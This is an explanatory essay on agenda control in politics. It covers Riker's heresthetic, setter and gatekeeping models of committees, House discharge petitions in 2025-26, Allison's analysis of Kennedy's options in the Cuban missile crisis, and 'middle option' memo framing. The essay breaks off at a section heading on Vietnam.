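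Riker's account of Lincoln's election in 1860 depends heavily on estimates. He claimed that a majority cycle existed among the three leading candidates, but voters marked only one choice, so he had to guess how they ranked the others. Mackie rejects the cycle, and therefore the claim that a contrived cycle led to the greatest event in American history.

Mackie titled his chapter on the Powell amendment in *Democracy Defended* "Assuming irrational actors". If writers at a student newspaper could see in March that the amendment would endanger school aid, supporters of aid could see it in July. Yet Riker's explanation requires that many of them voted for the amendment anyway. Perhaps they could not have explained a vote against desegregation to their constituents. That would make their votes rational, but it would also mean they were weighing more than the fate of the bill, which would make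 Riker's reconstruction of their preferences less certain.

### Replies to Mackie

Dowding thinks Mackie is strong on history and weaker on theory. Riker sometimes slides from "we cannot always tell whether someone manipulated a vote" to "we can never tell", which is a fallacy, but Dowding argues that Riker's main claim does not depend on it. Drew and colleagues defend Riker more broadly. They accept that relying on false facts is a serious failing, but say it does not invalidate the idea he was teaching. They also think regular statistical patterns may be hard to find, because Riker was explaining surprises and believed that few politicians were masters of the art.

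This is a fair defence of the claim that heresthetic is possible, because one worked example is enough to show that a new issue can split a majority. To show that this happens often, Riker does need cases that survive checking.

McLean (2002), in *William H. Riker and the Invention of Heresthetic(s)*, partly supports Riker. He starts one step before the vote, when politicians extract an agenda from the large and vague set of things that people might discuss. Drew and colleagues report McLean's view that historians and politicians had always known about vote-trading and agenda manipulation, and infer from this that the manipulation of dimensions is the more interesting part of Riker's work. But McLean also points out how inconclusive the empirical research has been.

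*Populism, Heresthetics and Political Stability* (Nagel 1993) examines how Richard Seddon, leader of New Zealand's Liberals, used heresthetic to keep a majority together. The country had few institutional barriers to change, so theories of cycling predict frequent upheaval, yet the Liberals governed from 1890 to 1912. Nagel gives Seddon much of the credit. Prohibition was one issue that could divide the party, and in 1893 rival prohibitionist and regular Liberal candidates stood in Christchurch and Auckland. Local licensing polls let voters decide the matter district by district, so a Liberal voter could oppose the bars in one vote and support Seddon in another. By 1908, fourteen of 76 districts had gone dry.

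Nagel agrees with Riker that heresthetic works but rejects Riker's conclusion about democracy, because Seddon's tactics can be seen as letting the majority have its way. He also notes that Seddon was long-winded and not eloquent, which supports the distinction between heresthetic and rhetoric. The case covers one country and one unusually gifted politician, so it provides little evidence of how often such tactics work.

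### Raising an issue from the advisor's chair

An advisor who wants to split a cabinet majority has to do it through the papers he writes, because he can't move an amendment or question a rival in public. He first needs to know where the majority's members disagree. Suppose the nine councillors in the table were ministers. The advisor would have to know that three supporters of the roundabout care about allotments and that only one opponent would be pleased to see them go. He can learn this from ministers' comments on earlier papers, their letters and their staff. If he misjudges two or three ministers, the majority could end up larger than before.

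He also needs a plausible reason to mention the allotments. An option memo usually supplies one, because it has sections on cost, legal risk and the people affected. Drew and colleagues describe a tactic of Riker's in which a "non-political friend" introduces the new dimension, in his example by bringing a case in a federal court. Reporters may suspect a manoeuvre, but without evidence they have to report it neutrally. Australian state governments that wanted to merge local councils set up review panels with "independent" in their names, apparently for the same reason. A career official already has a reputation for neutrality, so colleagues may not ask why he thought of the allotments.

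Some considerations are easier to use than others because they are harder to refute. Drew and colleagues compare two arguments for council mergers. Opponents can check the accounts to test the claim that mergers save money, but the claim that larger councils have more "strategic capacity" is hard to measure. An official's written warning that the roundabout may harm "community cohesion" is similarly hard to refute. Ministers who still want the roundabout can call the new issue irrelevant, refuse to discuss it or bring the decision forward. They can also ask for a redesign if the official raised the issue early enough.

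A single leader's reasons can conflict in the same way as the members of a coalition. Suppose the transport minister scores the roundabout at 8 for safety and the lights at 6. The official then adds a paragraph on roadworks. She dislikes roadworks, so she takes 4 points off the roundabout and 1 off the lights, and the lights now win by 5 to 4. If she had forgotten about the roadworks, the official has done his job by reminding her. But he is steering her if he mentions them because they count against the roundabout and leaves out the lights' higher running costs, which she would also have wanted to weigh.

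He can also press her to take a side on an issue that divides her supporters, much as Lincoln tried to do to Douglas. He might ask her to approve a public statement on whether the allotment holders will get new plots. If she promises the plots, she angers colleagues who are trying to cut spending, and if she refuses, she angers the gardeners. She may decide that the roundabout isn't worth the trouble, even though she still prefers it to other ways of making the junction safe.

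## How much does a committee gain by keeping proposals from a vote?

A committee that keeps a proposal from a vote leaves the default in place. The committee gains a good deal if it likes the default, but nothing if it wants a change. To get the change it wants, it must also stop other members from rewriting its bill.

These two powers are easiest to compare when the options lie along a line, such as the amount an assembly spends on roads. Suppose the middle member wants to spend 100 (m), the roads committee wants 130 (c), and the default is q. Every member prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, and minds spending 10 too much as much as spending 10 too little. If members can propose any amount, they end up at the middle member's 100.

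### Blocking a bill

Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay's *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees* (1983) considers a committee that can hold a bill back but cannot control what happens to it after releasing it. If the committee proposes 130, members will amend the bill to 100, so the committee is choosing between 100 and the default. It releases the bill only if m (100) is closer to c (130) than q, the default, is. Because m is 30 away from c, the committee blocks every bill when the default lies between 100 and 160.

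If the default is 140, for example, blocking leaves the committee 10 away from its ideal instead of 30. The most it can gain by blocking is 30, when the default is exactly 130. A committee that wants the same outcome as the middle member gains nothing. If the default is 60, the committee has to release the bill and accept 100, because 60 is even farther from its ideal.

### Making a final offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies a proposer with more power than this. The agenda setter makes one proposal that nobody can amend, and if voters reject it, they get a default set by law. The model is meant for officials such as a school superintendent who puts a budget to a referendum. She wants the largest budget she can get, perhaps because she believes the schools need it.

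Suppose the middle voter wants a budget of 100 and the default is 60. Rejecting the proposal would leave him 40 short, so he will accept a budget up to 40 too large, and the setter can get 140. In general, if the voter wants m and the default q is lower, the setter can get up to 2m − q. She therefore has more power when the default is further below what the voter wants. With a default of 90 she can get only 110, and with a default of 100 or more she cannot get any increase.

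The formula 2m − q depends on voters disliking a budget that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount. Romer and Rosenthal proved without that assumption that lowering the default never reduces the budget voters approve, as long as the default is below what the middle voter wants.

The roads committee wants 130, so under either arrangement it will not ask for more than that, even when it could get more.

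| Default | Result if the committee can only block | Result if it makes one final offer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 130 |
| 90 | 100 | 110 |
| 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 140 | 140 | 130 |
| 170 | 100 | 130 |

Blocking helps the committee only in the third and fourth rows, where it prefers the default to 100. The final offer helps the committee most when the default is so far from 100 that the middle member would accept almost anything else.

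Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, once a new bridge is worth building, its best size does not depend on the state of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a new one that they all consider too expensive.

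For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted a plan in Congress to cut waste by reviewing federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. If most members wanted to keep a programme, a default of zero would let the agency threaten them with losing it altogether. Romer and Rosenthal also concluded that most voters can be better off if a setter may levy some tax without their approval, because the setter then has less to threaten them with.

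All this depends on the offer being final. Ali and colleagues showed that a setter with enough rounds of proposals can sometimes get her favourite outcome, whatever the default. Rosenthal himself later warned, in *The Setter Model* (1990), that the model places "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school referendums came close to meeting the model's conditions. A district needed voters' approval to spend more than a certain sum each year. The law based that sum on the district's 1916 spending and let it grow by 6% a year. In many districts it was zero. If voters kept refusing, the schools could run out of money, and some did close for months. A superintendent in the 1970s had no control over this default sum, which makes it easier to separate its effect from the effect of her own choices.

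In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for 1971–72. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Controlling for income, tax costs and the number of children, they found that proposed budgets were 14.3% higher where voters thought the default was just below that level than where voters thought it was just above. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction fits the model.

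Voters also behaved as if they did not know about state grants, which averaged $229 per pupil. With the grants included, nearly every district's default was high enough to keep its schools open. Voters therefore often overestimated the threat of closure, which benefited the superintendents.

Voters in 42 of the 111 districts rejected the first proposal. Sixteen of those districts put the same budget to a second vote, and three asked for slightly more. Every district eventually passed a budget, though four needed four attempts. Ladha and colleagues suggest that some people may have changed their votes as closure came nearer.

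The most direct test came when Oregon changed the default. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its proposal could still spend at least as many dollars as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

Romer and Rosenthal took part in most of these tests of their own theory. But *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon from 1981 to 1986, also concludes that large districts used low defaults and implied closures to get larger budgets than voters wanted. In New York State, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 districts and found that only the large ones behaved much like budget-maximisers. Proposals in small districts were closer to what the middle voter wanted. This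 may be because people are harder to mislead about a school budget when they know the board members.

### Who may amend the bill

In the US House of Representatives, a special rule usually sets the terms for debating a major bill. The Rules Committee writes the rule, and the House adopts it by majority vote. An open rule allows any relevant amendment, a closed rule allows none from the floor, and a structured rule allows only those the committee has selected.

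Suppose the default is 60 and the roads committee has sent out a bill for 130. Under an open rule, members amend it to 100. Under a closed rule, they pass it at 130. Under a structured rule, the Rules Committee might allow an amendment to 120 but nothing lower, and members would pass the bill at 120. Or it might allow only amendments above 130, which members would debate and reject, leaving the bill at 130. The number of amendments a rule allows is therefore a poor measure of how much choice members have. Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills* reports that both the number and the scope of amendments have been shrinking.

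Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, tested a version of the closed rule on 20 committees of five business students. Each committee chose a point on a map, and members earned more points towards their course grades the closer the choice was to their own ideal. Seven committees used ordinary majority rule, and their choices were on average about 2 units from the point that theory predicted.

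In eight other committees, only one member, the convener, could put proposals to a vote. The convener's ideal was 131 units from the majority-rule point. On average, these committees chose points nearly 50 units from the majority-rule point, close to the line between it and the convener's ideal. The distance ranged from zero in one committee to more than 80 units in another. In the last five committees, the convener's ideal was only 47 units away, and the chosen points were about 10 units from the majority-rule point.

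None of the conveners in the group of eight got their ideal, although the setter model implies that they could have. If a committee failed to agree, the outcome was a point far off the map that was much worse for everyone. A convener with a single final offer could have used that threat to demand their ideal. But these conveners could make another proposal after a refusal, so members could hold out for a better one.

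### A second chance to block

Most committees in Congress cannot count on a closed rule. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast (1987) asked why they still had so much influence. A committee that releases a bill risks getting "rolled" on the floor, meaning that other members amend it until the committee would rather have kept it back. Members also seemed to defer to committees by voting down amendments that a majority wanted.

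Shepsle and Weingast argue that the committee had a second chance to block the bill. When the House and Senate passed different versions, a conference of members from both chambers negotiated a common text, which each chamber then had to accept or reject as it stood. Almost all the conferees came from the committees responsible for the bill. From 1981 to 1983, members from outside those committees made up less than 1% of House conferees and about 1% of Senate conferees on ordinary legislation.

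Suppose the default in the roads committee example is 140. If the committee can only block a bill at the start, it blocks it, and spending stays at 140. If it can also kill the bill at the end, it can safely release it. The committee will accept any amount between 120 and 140, since these are all at least as close to its preferred 130 as the default is. Members who want 100 know that if they amended the bill to 100, the committee would kill it in conference and spending would stay at 140. They therefore amend it to just over 120, and the committee accepts.

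To an onlooker, deference to a committee may look like respect for its expertise, and members may describe it that way themselves. Shepsle and Weingast think the committee's later veto explains why this deference lasts. The evidence from conferences shows that committees had the opportunity to use such a veto, but not how often members changed their votes because of it.

### Does the majority party control the gate?

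In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that the majority party's leaders are the House's main gatekeepers. They measure this with "roll rates", which show how often a bill passes even though most of a party's members vote against it. They found that this rarely happened to the majority party on final passage and happened far more often to the minority party. They concluded that majority leaders keep bills that would divide or defeat their party off the floor.

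Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist at Stanford, has long argued that the middle member of the whole House governs, rather than a party or committee. A majority of the House adopts its procedures as well as its laws, so a party or committee can keep a special power only while a majority allows it. In *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (2007), he pointed out that roll rates could differ between the parties even if neither controlled the agenda.

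Suppose there is no gatekeeper and every bill moves policy to 100. The middle member of the majority party wants 110, and the middle member of the minority party wants 60. Most of the majority party will oppose the bill only if the default is between 100 and 120, because only those defaults are closer to 110 than 100 is. Most of the minority party will oppose it if the default is between 20 and 100. If defaults are spread evenly along the line, the minority party will suffer four times as many rolls, simply because its middle member is further from 100.

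A low roll rate for the majority is therefore weak evidence of gatekeeping. The two theories disagree about defaults between 100 and 120, where Cox and McCubbins expect party leaders to block the bill and Krehbiel expects it to pass. To test them, a researcher has to estimate how many defaults fall in that range, which is difficult because a blocked bill produces no vote.

### Why would a majority put up with a gatekeeper?

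In *Gatekeeping*, Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel compare a right to block a proposal at the start with an ordinary veto at the end. They show that the veto is better by the Pareto criterion, meaning it can make someone better off and no one worse off. In the roads example with a default of 140, spending stays at 140 under gatekeeping but falls to about 120 under a veto. The middle member is much happier with 120, and the committee loses nothing. It is therefore puzzling that any body that writes its own rules would choose gatekeeping. Crombez and colleagues found few if any actual government institutions with a formal gatekeeping right that nobody could override.

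House committees can normally stop a bill by doing nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Discharge Rule in the House* calls this their "gatekeeping" function. But the House can override them with a discharge petition, which takes a bill away from a committee if 218 of the 435 members sign. A majority may tolerate gatekeeping because it has this remedy and cannot debate every bill. It may also want committees to study their subjects closely, which they have less reason to do if other members rewrite the result.

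The discharge petition is a slow remedy. A bill must normally wait in committee for 30 legislative days before a member can file a petition, though a special rule stuck in the Rules Committee needs only seven, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*. Once the petition has 218 signatures, it must wait at least seven more legislative days. Signing also carries political risk, because the Clerk publishes each signer's name and the date. Jackman (2016) argues that these drawbacks can deter even members who would gain from the bill. Virginia Foxx, who chairs the Rules Committee, expressed the leaders' view in the Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership*: "Nobody should ever sign a discharge petition if you're in the majority."

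### The petitions of 2025 and 2026

House members had largely forgotten the discharge petition for decades, but they revived it in the Congress that began in 2025. By November 2026 petitions had succeeded eight times, according to ABC Audio's *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026). Their subjects included aid to Ukraine and protected status for Haitian migrants. In January 2026 the House passed a three-year extension of health insurance subsidies that Republican leaders had opposed, after a petition forced the vote.

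The best-known petition concerned the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, collected 218 signatures to bypass Speaker Mike Johnson. The House then passed their bill by 427 votes to 1 in November 2025, and it became law. At least 209 members voted for the bill without having signed the petition. Some may have disliked the petition as a method. Others may have preferred to avoid a vote but been unwilling to oppose the bill in public. Gatekeeping spares members such awkward votes, which gives a majority another reason to tolerate it.

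The case also shows that roll rates can miss a loss of agenda control. Party leaders lost control of the agenda, but the majority party was not rolled because nearly all its members voted yes.

In 1987 Shepsle and Weingast argued that discharged bills almost never became law because the committee had a second chance in conference. The Epstein bill avoided a conference because the Senate accepted the House text. Shepsle and Weingast also noted that a petition can work indirectly, by pushing a committee to release a bill sooner than it would like. The Epstein petition seems to have worked on House leaders in a similar way. Exiled Policy's *The Discharge Petition Process Is a Way to Break the Legislative Logjam* lists it among the petitions that reached 218 signatures but never completed the procedure. The list also includes a petition on proxy voting for new parents.

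Massie's second Epstein petition reached 218 signatures in November 2026, from all 214 Democrats and four Republicans. ABC Audio describes the four as lame ducks, which fits Jackman's argument about costs, since party leaders have little left to threaten a departing member with. The petition gets the bill past the gatekeeper in the House, but even if the House passes it, Senate leaders could decline to take it up before the new Congress begins in January, according to Ya Libnan's *Rep. Thomas Massie forces new Epstein files showdown* (2026).

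In these cases, bills with majority support had to wait for months, which is evidence against the simplest version of Krehbiel's view, in which the middle member always gets her way. The cases are also evidence against any theory that treats gatekeeping as absolute, because a handful of majority-party members can join the other party and force a vote when their party has only a few seats to spare.

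### An official at the minister's door

An official who decides which submissions reach a minister has the same blocking power as the roads committee. If he holds one back, the default stays in place, so he gains only if he prefers the default to what the minister would have chosen. If he sends it up and she has time to rewrite it, she will turn it into what she wants.

An official who wants change therefore does better with a final offer. Suppose the minister would like to spend 100 on bridge repairs, and funding will fall to 60 if she signs nothing by Friday. If the official brings her a single plan for 140 on Thursday evening, she may well accept it. If funding would fall only to 90, he could not get more than 110. She should first ask someone other than the official what will happen if she refuses, because she might overestimate the danger, as Oregon's voters did with their schools. She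 could also adopt a version of Oregon's safety net, so that last year's funding continues until she decides otherwise.

A minister needs no petition to see a paper that an official has held back, because she can ask for it. But she may not know the paper exists if only its author and the official have seen it. Members of the House know which bills their committees are holding back, since every bill is public from the day a member introduces it. A register of all submissions, including those her office has held back, would give the minister the same information.

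The official may also have a second chance to block her. If he drafts the contract or the regulation that carries out her decision, he can tell her a month later that her changes are unworkable. If she expects this, she may settle in advance for something closer to what he wants, as members of Congress did when they expected trouble in conference. She can reduce his power by asking a different official to carry out the decision.

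## Why did Kennedy get the options he got in the Cuban missile crisis?

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy heard about them on Tuesday 16 October, and the following Monday he announced a naval blockade of the island. In between, a group of about fifteen advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExCom), worked out his options. The military options came largely from plans the armed services already had, though some advisers also worked to get particular options onto or off the list. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, so historians can check what the participants later claimed.

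### Three ways to explain a government's decision

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1969) used the crisis to compare three explanations of what governments do. He asked readers to imagine watching a chess game on a screen that shows the moves but not who makes them. Most people would assume that one player is trying to win, and Allison's rational actor model treats a government the same way. But several organisations might each control some of the pieces and move them by fixed routines, as in his organisational process model. Or several people with different aims might share control of the pieces and bargain over the moves, as in his bureaucratic politics model.

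Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, break a rational actor's decision into four steps. The actor sets goals, lists all the options, judges how well each serves the goals, and picks the best. People who explain a decision this way usually take the list of options as given, while Allison's other two models are meant to explain where it comes from.

In the organisational process model, a leader can choose only what some organisation has the people, equipment and training to do. Allison's example is Tsar Nicholas II, who in 1914 could mobilise the whole Russian army or none of it. Partial mobilisation might have alarmed Germany less, but the army had no way to carry it out. When no existing plan fits, an organisation looks for a new one first near the problem and then near what it already does, so new options tend to resemble old ones.

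In the bureaucratic politics model, officials below the top level frame most problems and write most of the options. Each sees the problem from the standpoint of his own job, and his main task is to give his superiors confidence in the course he favours. Superiors would rather keep their choices open until they know more. An official therefore has a reason to bring the president one firm proposal, even though the president would prefer several.

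### Six options

By Allison's account, the ExCom considered six main courses of action.

| Option | What the government already had | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Long experience of living within range of Soviet missiles | Kennedy had publicly promised to act |
| Diplomacy | Channels to Moscow and the United Nations, and American missiles in Turkey and Italy to trade | The missiles would become ready while diplomats talked |
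| Secret offer to Castro | A chance to separate him from Moscow | Soviet troops controlled the missiles |
| Invasion | Contingency plans and a Marine landing exercise already on the calendar | American troops would have to fight 20,000 Soviet troops |
| Air strike | A plan for a massive attack on Cuba | It might miss some missiles, and it would kill Russians |
| Blockade | Ships and a detailed Navy plan | It would not remove the missiles already there |

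Kennedy had ruled out the first option himself. In September, while Republicans were attacking him over Cuba, he denied that there were offensive missiles on the island and committed himself to act if the Soviet Union tried to put them there. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued at first that the missiles made little military difference, but Kennedy could hardly accept them after what he had said. As in Oregon's school referendums, a very bad default let anyone with a workable plan ask for more.

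Organisations also affected how long the advisers had to look for options. On 4 October officials decided to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but the plane did not photograph the missiles until ten days later. The Air Force and the CIA spent much of that time arguing over whose pilots should fly. By 21 October, intelligence officers thought 8 to 12 missiles could be fired at a few hours' notice. An earlier flight might have given the ExCom more time before any missile was ready, if there had already been enough on the ground to photograph.

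### The first day

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, met on 16 October. They agreed that they would rather do nothing than limit an air strike to the medium-range missiles, according to the editors' notes in University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. This account comes from notes that someone made in 1976 from transcripts that no longer seem to exist. If the 1976 notes are accurate, the Chiefs opposed a narrow strike from the first day.

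McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, had 40 minutes that afternoon to outline three courses of action for Kennedy. At the evening meeting, which Kennedy recorded, McNamara presented a political approach, a blockade combined with open surveillance of Cuba, and a military attack. The blockade was therefore the middle option from the beginning, which may in itself have made it more attractive.

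McNamara wanted an option between talking and bombing, and nobody needed the Navy's plans to think of a blockade. The Navy knew how to run one, and its ships and plans made his idea workable. The organisational process model therefore explains why the blockade was feasible within days better than it explains why anyone proposed it.

### The strike the civilians wanted

Kennedy and most of the ExCom first preferred a "surgical" air strike, meaning a quick attack on only the missiles. They left the details to the Air Force. Its planners started from an existing plan for large-scale action against Cuba, written for emergencies such as a Soviet move against Berlin. They planned an attack on the missile sites, storage depots and airfields, and for the Navy's sake they added the artillery facing the American naval base at Guantánamo. ExCom members repeatedly said they could not understand why the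 attack needed so many flights.

Allison traces much of this to American manuals' classification of the missiles as "mobile". Planners therefore assumed that the crews might move the missiles before the bombers arrived, and concluded that an air strike would have to cover a wide area. In the second week, closer study showed that moving a missile and setting it up again took six days. Officials reclassified the missiles as "movable", worked out a detailed surgical strike and added it to the list of options, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade.

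Kennedy asked about the surgical strike again on Sunday 21 October. In Allison's telling, General Walter Sweeney, who led the Tactical Air Command, falsely replied that the Air Force could guarantee no more than 90% effectiveness. The official record in Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) instead attributes the figure to General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and gives his words as "The best we can offer you is to destroy 90% of the known missiles."

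The Americans had located about 30 missiles but assumed there were about 48 on the island, based on the number of trips a Soviet ship had made. Destroying 90% of the known missiles would therefore have removed only about 27 of the 48, or 56%. Even a perfect strike on the known missiles would have left about 18. Allison may be right that the manual made the planners too cautious about the missiles they had found, but correcting it would not have helped anyone find the rest.

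Sweeney's figures also suggest that even the smallest strike on the missiles would have been large. He wanted six aircraft for each launcher, or about 250 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). Attacking anti-aircraft missile sites and keeping fighters over three Cuban airfields would take about 100 more. He strongly recommended destroying the Soviet-made fighters and bombers on the ground as well, which brought the total to 500. In the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, Taylor tells the other Chiefs that Sweeney needed "an additional 150", which fits the increase from 350 to 500. The civilians' version would have halved the largest plan but still required about 250 sorties.

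According to the official notes, Kennedy himself agreed with the military that any strike should probably include the fighters and bombers. The State Department's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* adds that everyone agreed military action must include invading and occupying Cuba. McNamara, who opposed a strike on Monday morning, joined the two generals in telling Kennedy that a strike would inevitably lead to an invasion. Kennedy could no longer choose a strike as a limited measure, because his defence secretary and all his military advisers expected an invasion to follow.

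### How the blockade became workable

Kennedy spent Wednesday 17 October campaigning in Connecticut so the Soviet government would not suspect anything. While he was away, McNamara argued for the blockade and won over the president's brother and attorney general, Robert Kennedy, and the president's speechwriter and close adviser, Theodore Sorensen. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen met the president at the airport that evening, and Sorensen gave him a four-page memo on where the advisers agreed and disagreed. The strongest argument against a strike was that it could not be surgical. The president tentatively chose the blockade on Thursday evening.

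Robert Kennedy had also objected on moral grounds, comparing a surprise attack on Cuba to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. On Sunday he was still calling the strike "a Pearl Harbor type of attack". This resembles Riker's heresthetic, because it added a moral consideration to what had been a military question. It also meant the president could no longer order the strike without doing what his brother had condemned.

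The Joint Chiefs still wanted to attack. On Friday they agreed to recommend a massive strike without warning, though they disagreed about invading. The National Security Council met on Saturday to settle the matter, and the minutes list Taylor as the only one of the Chiefs present (National Security Council, 1962).

A blockade would stop new missiles but leave those already in Cuba in place, so Kennedy kept the strike in reserve. On Sunday he ordered the armed forces to be ready to attack on Monday morning or at any time that week. His brother wanted to begin with the blockade and then "play for the breaks". A blockade would also leave the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who could avoid a fight by turning his ships around.

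The Chiefs may have helped the blockade by asking for such a large strike. Unlike Oregon's voters, Kennedy had a third option besides the proposal and the bad default, because McNamara had suggested the blockade. Every extra target and warning of an invasion made the strike look worse compared with the blockade. The Chiefs might have had a better chance of getting Kennedy to attack if they had offered a narrower strike on Tuesday, when he still favoured one.

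### The Navy's line

Routines can also change an option after a leader has chosen it. On 23 October the British ambassador suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think. Kennedy's aides Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger later wrote that Kennedy agreed and overruled the Navy's protests.

Allison doubts that the Navy moved the blockade line closer to Cuba, as Kennedy had ordered. On 26 October sailors boarded the freighter *Marucla* 180 miles north-east of Nassau, after a destroyer had trailed it since the previous evening. Allison calculates that the destroyer must have been on the Navy's original line, 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. He infers that the line never moved, and that Kennedy probably had to let one or more Soviet ships through it to get the delay he wanted.

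Allison admits that his version is somewhat speculative, and it is much weaker than his account of the air strike. We can't tell from a destroyer's position whether the Navy defied an order, received it late or persuaded Kennedy to drop it. In the most famous scene, Admiral George Anderson waves a manual of naval regulations at McNamara and tells him "It's all in there". Allison's source for this is a 1966 book by the journalist Elie Abel. The story may be true, but a journalist's reconstruction is not enough to prove that routines overrode a president.

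### Can a president override his officials?

Stephen Krasner, in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), disputed the view that a president's own government controls him. He argued that a president appoints the heads of the large departments, who tend to share his values, and can compel officials to produce alternatives when he gives an issue his attention. Even when he ignores an issue, officials know that he may punish them for defying him. In October 1962 Kennedy gave Cuba nearly all his attention, and the men he trusted most included McNamara, whom he had appointed, and his brother.

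Krasner's argument works well for the blockade but less well for the surgical strike, which Kennedy asked about more than once without getting a detailed plan in the first week. His authority was of little use because he did not know to question the word "mobile" in a manual. Bendor and Hammond similarly argue that officials with better information have the most influence over a president who does not realise how little he knows.

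Bendor and Hammond admire Allison's book *Essence of Decision* (1971), which expanded the article, but find it hard to tell what his models assume. Officials in the organisational model are supposed to follow routines, yet they also have conflicting goals and sometimes manipulate the agenda, so they are hard to distinguish from officials in the bureaucratic model. If either model can explain almost any behaviour, no evidence can support one over the other.

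They also argue that simple routines can produce many options. Allison liked to compare foreign policy to chess, which has only six kinds of piece but a practically unlimited number of possible games. A navy can also combine its routines in different ways. The ExCom distinguished between blockades of offensive weapons, of all arms, and of all strategic goods, including fuel. These options let Kennedy increase the pressure gradually, and he had them because the Navy already knew how to find, follow and stop ships.

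Bendor and Hammond ask why a president would need to bargain with advisers he can dismiss. He might have to if they have powerful friends in Congress, but Bendor and Hammond see little sign of deal-making in the ExCom. The former secretary of state Dean Acheson tried and failed to persuade Kennedy to attack, and left with no doubt that the decision was Kennedy's. Perhaps the advisers all wanted the missiles gone without a nuclear war and disagreed only about how to achieve it. If so, they were trying to persuade one another, and the result depended more on their arguments and information than on their bargaining power.

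David Welch argued in 1992 that there was little evidence for the models' predictions. One of the best known is that an official's views depend on his job: "Where you stand depends on where you sit." This prediction has a mixed record in the missile crisis. The Chiefs wanted to use force, as the model predicts, but McNamara, who ran the same department, led the case for the blockade. Allison lists McCone, the director of the CIA, among the supporters of a strike, yet in the official notes of 21 October McCone agrees with Robert Kennedy that the blockade should come first, with a strike and an invasion ready to follow. Allison allows for such cases by adding that personality and past commitments also matter, but this makes the prediction harder to test.

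Allison revised the book in 1999 with the historian Philip Zelikow. The new edition draws on the White House recordings, renames the organisational process model "organizational behavior", and pays more attention to what organisations make possible. Barton Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition still fails to explain the crisis or to resolve some of the first edition's conceptual problems.

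These are good reasons not to treat the models as tested theories. But the crisis should have been a hard case for them, as Allison points out, because a small group was making one decision under extreme danger with the president's full attention. If an old plan and a manual could still delay an option by a week, existing plans and manuals probably matter more on ordinary days, when a president has ten minutes for a subject.

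### Routine or intention

An option can be missing because nobody's routine produces it or because somebody deliberately leaves it out, and only the second is an attempt to influence the decision-maker's choice. Most of the examples in Allison's book concern routine, but he also writes that organisations have an interest in "controlling, rather than presenting, choices", for instance by placing the one serious option between two extremes.

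The surgical strike seems to have suffered from both an earlier classification and the Chiefs' own preferences. Whoever first classified the missiles as mobile was not trying to influence Kennedy's decision about Cuba. The Chiefs, however, had agreed on the first day that they did not want to strike only the missiles. There is no evidence that they inflated their figures to prevent such a strike, and they had a sound military reason to attack the Cuban airfields, since planes based there could hit back. On Sunday Sweeney recommended the larger strike directly to Kennedy. This was ordinary advice that Kennedy could question, unlike leaving out the smaller strike and letting him think that nobody could carry it out.

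If an option is missing because of routine, a decision-maker can ask the same office to work it out and give the office time, which is roughly how the surgical strike reached the list in the second week. If the office does not want her to have the option, asking again may only bring her stronger arguments against it, so she needs someone else to draft the option.

Bendor and Hammond describe how the US Navy used several teams to develop the same key part of its Polaris missile. If each team has a probability p of succeeding and the teams work independently, the probability that at least one of n teams succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three teams with a 40% chance each, that probability is 78%. Kennedy could have asked three groups to design a surgical strike, but their work would not have been independent if all three had relied on the same manual for information about the missiles.

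## Does the middle of three options win because it is in the middle?

People seem more likely to choose an option when it is in the middle, at least when they are choosing a camera or acting as jurors in an invented case. In government, the middle option often has a bigger advantage, because the people who wrote the memo put it between two options they expected the decision-maker to reject.

In *Military Force and the Fallacy of the Middle Way*, Paul Pillar describes a time-honoured technique among American officials. They arrange three options by cost or risk and put the one they prefer in the middle. It looks balanced only because of the two options they have placed around it.

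Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, complained about the same habit. In *Crisis and Confrontation*, he says that a typical department presents "two absurd alternatives as straw men" around its preferred option, so a president who knew nothing could satisfy his departments by always choosing Option Two. Kissinger saw many of these memos, but he was also competing with the departments for influence over Nixon, so he had a reason to describe their work at its worst.

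### Option B in Vietnam

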